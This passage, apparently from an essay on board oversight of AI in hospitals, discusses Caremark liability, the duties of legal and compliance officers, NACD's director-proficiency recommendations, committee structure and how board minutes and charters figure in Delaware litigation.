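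The directors' legal exposure depends on where this process breaks down. If they had never arranged to hear about the safety of clinical tools, and the radiologists' complaints went to a software help desk, a plaintiff could argue that the board had utterly failed to set up a reporting system. Boeing is the closest precedent. According to JD Supra, employees' safety complaints there reached only managers below the senior level. Boeing's board had an audit committee for general risk, as NACD's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, but that was not enough to get the case dismissed. By the same logic, a yearly presentation on AI strategy might not help the hospital's directors much. But if the hospital had a working safety system that lost a single complaint, the case would look more like AmSouth's, and the directors would probably win.

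The other basis for Caremark liability is consciously ignoring what the reporting system reveals. The committee would be doing this if it received the executive's report and two more like it and never discussed them. A clear explanation would then count against the directors, because they could not easily claim not to have understood that the tool was missing cancers.

Suppose the committee kept the tool running with a radiologist checking every scan, and the hospital still missed a patient's cancer. Keeping the tool might have been a poor decision, but it would not be bad faith. If the executive had hidden the test results to protect the project, the directors would have a strong defense, but she might not. Since the McDonald's ruling, officers have generally had to address or report red flags in their own areas. Sidley (2023) adds that some warnings may be so prominent that any officer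 would have to report them.

Even the strongest of these claims might fail, as the SolarWinds claim did, without a violation of what Mondaq calls positive law (enacted rules such as statutes and regulations). A plaintiff suing the hospital's directors would therefore look for both injured patients and a broken rule about medical devices or patient care.

### The general counsel and the compliance officer

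In April 2026 Peregrine said that boards should make sure management has empowered the general counsel and the chief compliance officer to advise on every state and federal law that may affect the organization's use of AI. Both officers' formal duties should include briefing the board's compliance committee on those laws. The briefing could be a seminar or a written document, but he would keep it separate from the committee's traditional compliance work. He also wants both officers to coordinate with management's AI team so that the board and the executives don't run unconnected compliance efforts.

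These duties have changed with Peregrine's expectations of federal regulation. In April 2022 he expected rules on fairness, transparency, safety and cybersecurity, privacy, and sustainability, and wanted the two officers to prepare for them together. In 2023 he and Jarrard still expected the officers to anticipate new rules, and also to help the organization evaluate AI investments. By autumn 2025 the Trump administration had published an AI action plan that aimed to remove burdensome regulation, and Peregrine concluded that there would probably be no national regulatory scheme. He told boards to ask their compliance officers whether the organization needed internal controls or should look for industry guidance.

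Some federal rules do apply, and Peregrine cites those of the FDA, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, and the financial services regulators. WilmerHale's *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in January that state AI regulations were multiplying, while surveys showed that only a minority of boards had adopted formal governance frameworks. A health system with hospitals in three states may face different rules in each state for the same tool.

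Peregrine's 2023 article for the magazine Corporate Counsel, *The CLO's Role as the Board's AI 'Traffic Cop'*, describes a further job for the general counsel. (CLO stands for chief legal officer, his usual term for the general counsel.) The article presents the risks of AI as a new opportunity for the general counsel to support corporate governance. His other advice suggests what this role involves. If an AI project threatens jobs, for example, the committee that oversees technology and the one that oversees the workforce both have an interest, and in December 2025 he suggested that the general counsel bring them together for a joint meeting. He had already written in November 2022, in an article that was not about AI, that the general counsel is well placed to alert the board to overlapping jurisdiction.

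In Peregrine's scheme, the general counsel does not set the AI strategy. Eric Dodson Greenberg, the chief legal officer of Cox Media Group, argues in *Put the General Counsel in Charge of AI Strategy* (2026) that the general counsel should lead it, because strategies led by the IT department with advice from committees tend to "die in execution" and general counsel are good at solving problems. He may be right about execution, but a general counsel who ran the AI program would also be advising the board on whether her own program was safe and legal. The NACD forum found that directors value general counsel who are independent and willing to challenge the organization's leaders, and Peregrine's division of labor makes that easier.

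The CCO needs similar independence. McDermott's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023) explains that a CCO's duty of oversight may extend across the whole company. A CCO would therefore find it hard to argue that a failing clinical tool was the IT department's responsibility.

### Does board involvement slow innovation?

Peregrine reports that many technology leaders, researchers, scientists and developers resist a strong role for the board. They believe that any board monitoring will needlessly hold back innovation and make the organization lose its competitive advantage. They add that in a hospital this means less efficient care for patients. In the first of the December 2025 AHLA episodes, Peregrine conceded that they might have "some amount of justification" and called some of their criticism fair, especially of directors who do not understand the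 technology.

He replies that AI needs checks and balances, which must come from people with a fiduciary obligation to the organization, not from the operational side. Without federal regulation, he says, the board's Caremark obligations require it to make sure a system of compliance and risk oversight exists. He warns that directors who declared AI too complex and walked away would face "catastrophic" liability that no insurance would cover.

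The argument about checks and balances is the best of these, although Peregrine puts it slightly wrong, because senior executives are fiduciaries too. The board is a useful check because its members mostly did not propose the project, do not run it and will not be embarrassed if it stops. The insurance warning is too broad, since coverage depends on the policy, and Delaware law lets companies buy insurance for liabilities that they could not reimburse.

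Peregrine shows that a board needs some oversight of AI, but he does not resolve the technologists' concern about how much time it will take. The Caremark duty does not settle this either, because a board can meet it by receiving good reports and acting on serious warnings, without approving each new tool.

Peregrine's division of authority answers the concern about delay better than his legal argument does. Waiting for a board vote can delay a project, but monitoring a tool already in use need not. If the board votes only on large commitments and leaves routine adoption to management, most projects will never have to wait for a meeting. He and Geetter also recommended starting with low-risk uses such as back-office support, which staff can try while the compliance team builds its controls. When he wrote about the NACD's 2024 report on technology oversight, Peregrine told boards to listen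 to researchers and developers when designing the oversight system. They are the people most likely to know which approvals would cause pointless delay.

Other advisers claim that good governance helps innovation. WilmerHale's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) describes it as a potential competitive advantage that lets organizations "innovate with confidence." Tapestry Networks (2025) reports that directors and technology experts at two dinners in December 2024 also discussed frameworks that would foster innovation. The claim is plausible, since doctors may be more willing to use a tool if they know someone is checking it. But it is the opinion of directors and of firms that advise them, and neither they nor Peregrine gives figures on how long board review takes or how many failures it prevents.

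Peregrine concedes part of the objection, and that part is also the hardest to fix. Directors who do not understand a proposal will either delay it with basic questions or approve it without real scrutiny, no matter how carefully the organization has divided authority between them and management.

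## Director literacy, committees and the written record

Peregrine's remedy for directors who do not understand AI comes largely from NACD. In October 2024, NACD published a report by a commission whose members came from technology, finance, the military, higher education, insurance, law and other fields. Peregrine distrusts the phrase "best practice" because nobody has a process for confirming that a practice is the best. He told AHLA listeners in December 2025 that he looks instead at who prepared the advice and who is adopting it. On that basis, he rated the NACD report above consulting firms' surveys and called it "the best we have."

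That is fair, but the commission relied on its members' experience and on surveys of directors. It did not test whether boards that follow its advice catch more problems. NACD also sells director training, so it benefits when boards decide they need it.

### What the NACD commission recommended

Kenny and Denzel, in *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, set out the commission's ten recommendations under three aims: oversight, insight and foresight.

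The board and management should agree on how the organization's values limit its use of technology, which committee handles what, what role the board has in overseeing data, and which decisions need the board's approval. Boards often set approval thresholds in dollars, but the commission pointed out that a pilot of a new technology usually costs too little to reach them. The commission would also weigh legal risk and the effect on customers and their trust. This approach improves on Peregrine's decision tree, which he justifies by the large sums involved. For example, a hospital could try a free sepsis model on one ward without reaching a dollar threshold, but the patients there would still bear the risk.

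Deeper insight means directors learn about the technologies that matter to the business, assess their own knowledge and get useful measurements from management. The commission warned that demanding a specific financial return from an early pilot can end a promising project. Peregrine wants boards to ask executives what return they expect from AI, but boards should probably exempt pilots.

To exercise foresight, the board tests the assumptions behind management's strategy and sets aside time to discuss what may come next. One board color-coded the previous year's agendas to see how much time it had spent looking backward. Peregrine especially likes this part of the report, and suggests making AI a standing agenda item for the next five or ten meetings.

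The commission wrote about technology in general, mainly for companies with investors, so a hospital has to pick out what applies to it. Generative AI is one of thirteen technologies on the commission's watch list, which also includes directed energy and space technology.

### How much every director should know

Peregrine sums up the report's advice on insight as "proficiency, proficiency, proficiency." He thinks every director needs some understanding of AI, because the people who run it work with it every day and constantly bring the board new proposals. A board that starts late is always catching up and cannot evaluate a difficult decision. Management then loses confidence in the board, and their relationship gets worse. In the April 2026 AHLA episode, he said that a board that doesn't keep up ends up answering "whatever you say" to every proposal.

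Peregrine does not expect directors to become engineers, and he admits that he is no technologist himself. The NACD commission declined to give a single definition of proficiency, but it expected directors to know enough to ask about a technology's indirect consequences, and it compared this to being able to read a balance sheet. Goodwin (2026) sets a similar standard for directors who use AI in their own board work, asking for working literacy rather than technological expertise. In the earlier X-ray example, a director could ask whether other tools rely on the same machines without knowing any statistics.

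The law requires less of directors than Peregrine does, because poor AI proficiency alone is not bad faith. The case for proficiency is practical, since a reporting system is of little use if directors cannot tell a reassuring answer from an evasive one.

In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71 percent chose AI as a skill their board needed to strengthen. Nobody has published comparable figures for nonprofit hospital boards, but their need could well be greater because their members are often local volunteers.

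Peregrine also wants boards to evaluate whether directors are learning. He mentions a chief executive who told employees to train themselves in AI, and thinks it appropriate to "turn that lens on the board." The NACD commission suggested peer reviews of directors, sometimes run by an outside firm, and a matrix of each director's skills.

For Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers reported what their boards had done over six months to improve their understanding of AI. Of the 69 public companies that answered, 77 percent had held management briefings or education sessions at meetings, 26 percent had brought in outside experts, and 4 percent had made AI competence a factor in evaluations. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) describes nominating committees as already integrating AI expertise into evaluations, which looks optimistic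 beside Deloitte's 4 percent.

Management briefings are popular, inexpensive and relevant, but directors who rely on them learn about AI from the executives whose work they are supposed to check. Board evaluations are also limited, because directors are unlikely to point out gaps in a longtime colleague's understanding. In PwC's survey, 49 percent of directors thought their boards' assessments were not candid enough.

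### The whole board or a committee

The NACD commission expected every director to engage with technology, which Peregrine calls a "whole of board" approach. By April 2026 he was asking whether directors still had time for it. The studies he has seen put a director's total commitment at 300 to 350 hours a year, or six to seven hours a week. A director who gave a tenth of that time to AI would spend less than one working week a year on it. Many directors also have demanding jobs or sit on other boards. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, a survey of more than 500 senior executives, 47 percent thought some of their directors served on too many boards.

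Peregrine fears that directors who cannot keep up will resign, or will stay and simply rely on management and outside advisers. He therefore asks whether boards should delegate much of the work to one or more committees, such as technology and human capital committees, but he does not answer the question.

He had been warier of delegating decisions in the second of the December 2025 AHLA episodes. He said that management would ideally report to the full board, but that a shortage of proficient directors made it sensible for a technology committee to do much of the work and report back. He called whether the committee should also make decisions in the board's place "a tough one," and leaned against it for a new technology with such large risks and rewards. Within a few months he moved from reluctance to treating delegation as a serious option because AI was developing so quickly. He had read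 that its abilities were doubling every six to eight months.

Peregrine also said in December that NACD "clearly recommends" a technology committee, which overstates the report. The commission advised boards only to consider a dedicated committee, and thought one most useful during a major disruption or digital transformation. It kept overall technology strategy with the full board and wanted each standing committee to oversee the technology in its own field. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 62 percent of 146 respondents said their board had set aside time for a full-board discussion of AI, and only 6 percent had a dedicated technology committee to oversee it.

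In *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Maciejko of the Board AI Institute and three coauthors recommend spreading AI oversight across existing committees. The risk committee would oversee controls, the audit committee assurance and disclosure, and the human capital committee the workforce. This is attractive for hospitals because the committee that reviews patient safety already understands what a missed diagnosis means. But with oversight divided, nobody may notice when the same supplier's software is causing problems in both billing and radiology.

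A sensible compromise for a large health system is a small committee that studies AI closely, while the full board keeps the decisions that could affect many patients or jobs. A small hospital may not have enough directors for that. Peregrine would not let the committee's members serve on three or four others, and he thinks it "nuts" to put the same person on the AI and audit committees. He reports that directors like AI committees and want to serve on them, so volunteers should be easy to find, though it is harder to find ones who know the subject.

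Delaware law permits any of these arrangements, and in *SolarWinds* even directors whose committees had allegedly done poor work escaped liability. But Peregrine believes that having a committee does not excuse the other directors from learning about AI.

Directors could also save time by using AI to summarize their reading. In PwC's survey, 99 percent of executives thought boards should use AI for oversight. Peregrine, who calls himself a "get off my lawn guy" on the subject, has seen no evidence that these tools materially improve governance and some evidence that they overwhelm directors with information and options. Deloitte found that 47 percent of public companies did not expressly support the use of AI in board work.

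### Whether to recruit an expert

Peregrine expects hospitals to compete with "every corporation in America" for directors who know AI, and he advises boards to hire search firms, be patient and spend money. He has long favored paying nonprofit directors and sees no reason why a billion-dollar charity should rely on volunteers. If state law limits what a hospital can pay a director, he would bring the expert in as a paid special adviser to the committee.

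In making this argument, Peregrine did not mention that directors who take a salary might lose the protection from negligence claims that state laws often give unpaid directors. Hiring an outside adviser avoids that problem, but Peregrine wants fiduciaries to check AI, and an adviser usually owes only contractual duties. Directors would still have to judge proposals themselves after the adviser had explained them.

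Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, are more doubtful about recruiting specialists. In *Board Oversight of AI*, they argue that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to be a good public company director, and that very few companies depend on AI enough to need such a person. Other directors may defer to the expert and stop learning about AI themselves. The expert may also own shares in AI companies or have ties to suppliers, and a hospital buying from those companies would have to manage the conflict carefully. The partners would still not discourage a board that found a good candidate.

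The danger of deference is the strongest of these points, because the other directors would come to depend on the expert in the way Peregrine worries that boards depend on management. The NACD commission also warned of deference, and one member said that "get someone from Silicon Valley" was no solution. Society for Corporate Governance (2026) adds that expertise in a fast-moving field becomes outdated unless the director stays active in it. The D&O Diary objects more broadly that each seat given to a single-subject expert leaves one fewer for someone who understands the business. A hospital board, for example, might lose a nurse or a former hospital executive.

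The Debevoise partners would rely more on management and outside experts. Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen experts, on matters they reasonably believe are within those people's competence. This is mainly a defense to claims of carelessness, and it would not help a director who knew the experts' assurances were false.

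The disagreement with Peregrine is small, since both sides want baseline literacy for every director and would use outside advisers. They differ over how hard boards should look for a specialist director, and most boards are not looking very hard. In PwC's survey, 27 percent of directors rated specialized expertise as very important in their next recruit, compared with 81 percent for fit with the board's culture. Most hospitals would probably do better to educate their current directors and hire an adviser for difficult decisions. A large research hospital that develops its own AI has a stronger case for recruiting a specialist.

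### What Peregrine wants in writing

Peregrine's advice on documentation is mostly about how the board should run. In April 2026 he said boards should "establish a record that we're holding management accountable," referring to whether expensive AI projects had produced the promised results. He also recommends dashboards, recurring agenda items, written rules on which decisions need approval, and a committee charter that defines the scope of review and whether the committee only advises. These all create records, but he does not present them chiefly as evidence for a lawsuit.

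The D&O Diary advises boards to document fully how they carry out their oversight, so that they can later show they did it. This matters in Delaware partly because section 220 of the state's corporation statute lets shareholders inspect a company's records, which they often do before suing.

### How shareholders get board records

A shareholder who wants to see board minutes must show a proper purpose. If the purpose is to investigate mismanagement, the shareholder needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Mondaq's *Stockholders Increased Use of Delaware Books and Records Demands* describes this as a low bar. Perkins Coie (2025) explains that courts used to allow access to emails as well if the formal records were not enough.

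In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect corporate records. Under the amended text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the records they may inspect include minutes of board and committee meetings, records of board actions, and materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken." Emails are not on the list. Slides from a briefing that ended without a decision may not be either, though a shareholder could argue that they are.

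A company that keeps poor records gets less benefit from the change. If it has no minutes, a court may order it to produce their "functional equivalents," Reed Smith explains. A shareholder who shows a "compelling need" may also obtain other records, and Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) raises the question of whether that exception will undo the rule. The first decision on the amended statute, *Moran v. Unation*, came in December 2025. It settled little because the company never appeared to defend itself, as A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) recounts.

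Formal records do not always satisfy a court. Dayforce, a software company that had agreed to a takeover, gave shareholders 54 documents, including formal board materials, according to the opinion on Law.co. Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes* reports that in August 2026 a magistrate still found a credible basis to investigate how the board had deliberated.

The amendment can also help directors after a suit begins. According to the bill's synopsis, quoted on the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, information from the inspected records becomes part of the shareholder's complaint, so a judge can read the full minutes rather than only the sentences the shareholder chose to quote. Since most Caremark cases end at this stage, good minutes may be the directors' best chance of an early dismissal.

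Nonprofit hospitals should not rely much on the new limits, because a state attorney general can usually demand documents, including emails, under the state's own laws, and a bankruptcy trustee takes control of the hospital's files. Good minutes matter for these boards because they may be the only reliable account of a meeting held years earlier.

### What minutes can prove

Gaps in the minutes can hurt directors, as they did at Blue Bell. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a Caremark case about a company's financial reporting, the shareholder had inspected the company's records before suing. Duane Morris explains that the judge drew inferences in the shareholder's favor from what the minutes left out. On a motion to dismiss, a court may infer that a discussion missing from the minutes never happened.

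Suppose a hospital committee hears that its sepsis model is missing patients. The minutes might read:

> The chief medical information officer gave a presentation on AI. Discussion followed.

This proves that the committee met and that AI came up, which is some evidence of a reporting system. It proves nothing about the response. If the slides contained the bad news, the minutes could even hurt the directors, because a plaintiff could show that they received a red flag and could point to no sign that they did anything about it. A better entry would read:

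> The chief medical information officer reported that the sepsis model had missed 9 of 40 cases since January, most of them at night. A director asked why. The officer answered that nurses recorded vital signs less often overnight. The committee directed management to require readings every two hours and to report the results in May.

Now a judge can see the question, the answer, the decision and the follow-up date. Even if the decision proves wrong, perhaps because the night shift has too few nurses to take the readings, the minutes would help show that the directors made it in good faith. If the promised report is missing from the May minutes, however, that would suggest that nobody was paying attention.

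Peregrine opposes using AI to write board minutes because he thinks software cannot sense the directors' emphasis and tone the way a board secretary can. He may underrate the software, but good minutes are much shorter than a transcript, so somebody still has to decide what belongs in the permanent record.

### When the paperwork promises too much

A written commitment can also be used against the board. Jessica Lewis of WilmerHale warned in July 2026 that plaintiffs often treat a committee's charter as the standard the directors should have met. If a board gives an AI committee a "very lofty charter" and something goes wrong, she said, the charter becomes "exhibit one." A charter that spells out the directors' duties makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know those duties, though breaching the charter is not in itself bad faith.

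Peregrine's model could lead a board to promise too much, because he wants the board's AI structure to cover strategy, research, acquisitions, investments, deployment, compliance, reputation and the workforce. A hospital with two hundred AI tools would find it impossible to keep a charter promise to "ensure the safety of all AI." Its board would be safer promising a quarterly review of the tools that management rates as most dangerous to patients, and then holding that review every quarter. Many boards can still get the wording right, since only 27 percent of respondents to NACD's 2025 survey said their board had written AI oversight into committee charters.

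A complete file does not prove that anyone exercised judgment. Denzel, who presented the NACD commission's recommendations with Kenny, uses the term "vibe governance" for boards that feel reassured because the company has a policy, a framework and a training program. She asks who is responsible for the outcome and "what evidence shows" that the controls work. A committee could record a question, an answer and a follow-up date at every meeting while the sepsis model kept missing cases at night. It would have to check whether the number of missed cases had fallen to know if its oversight was working.
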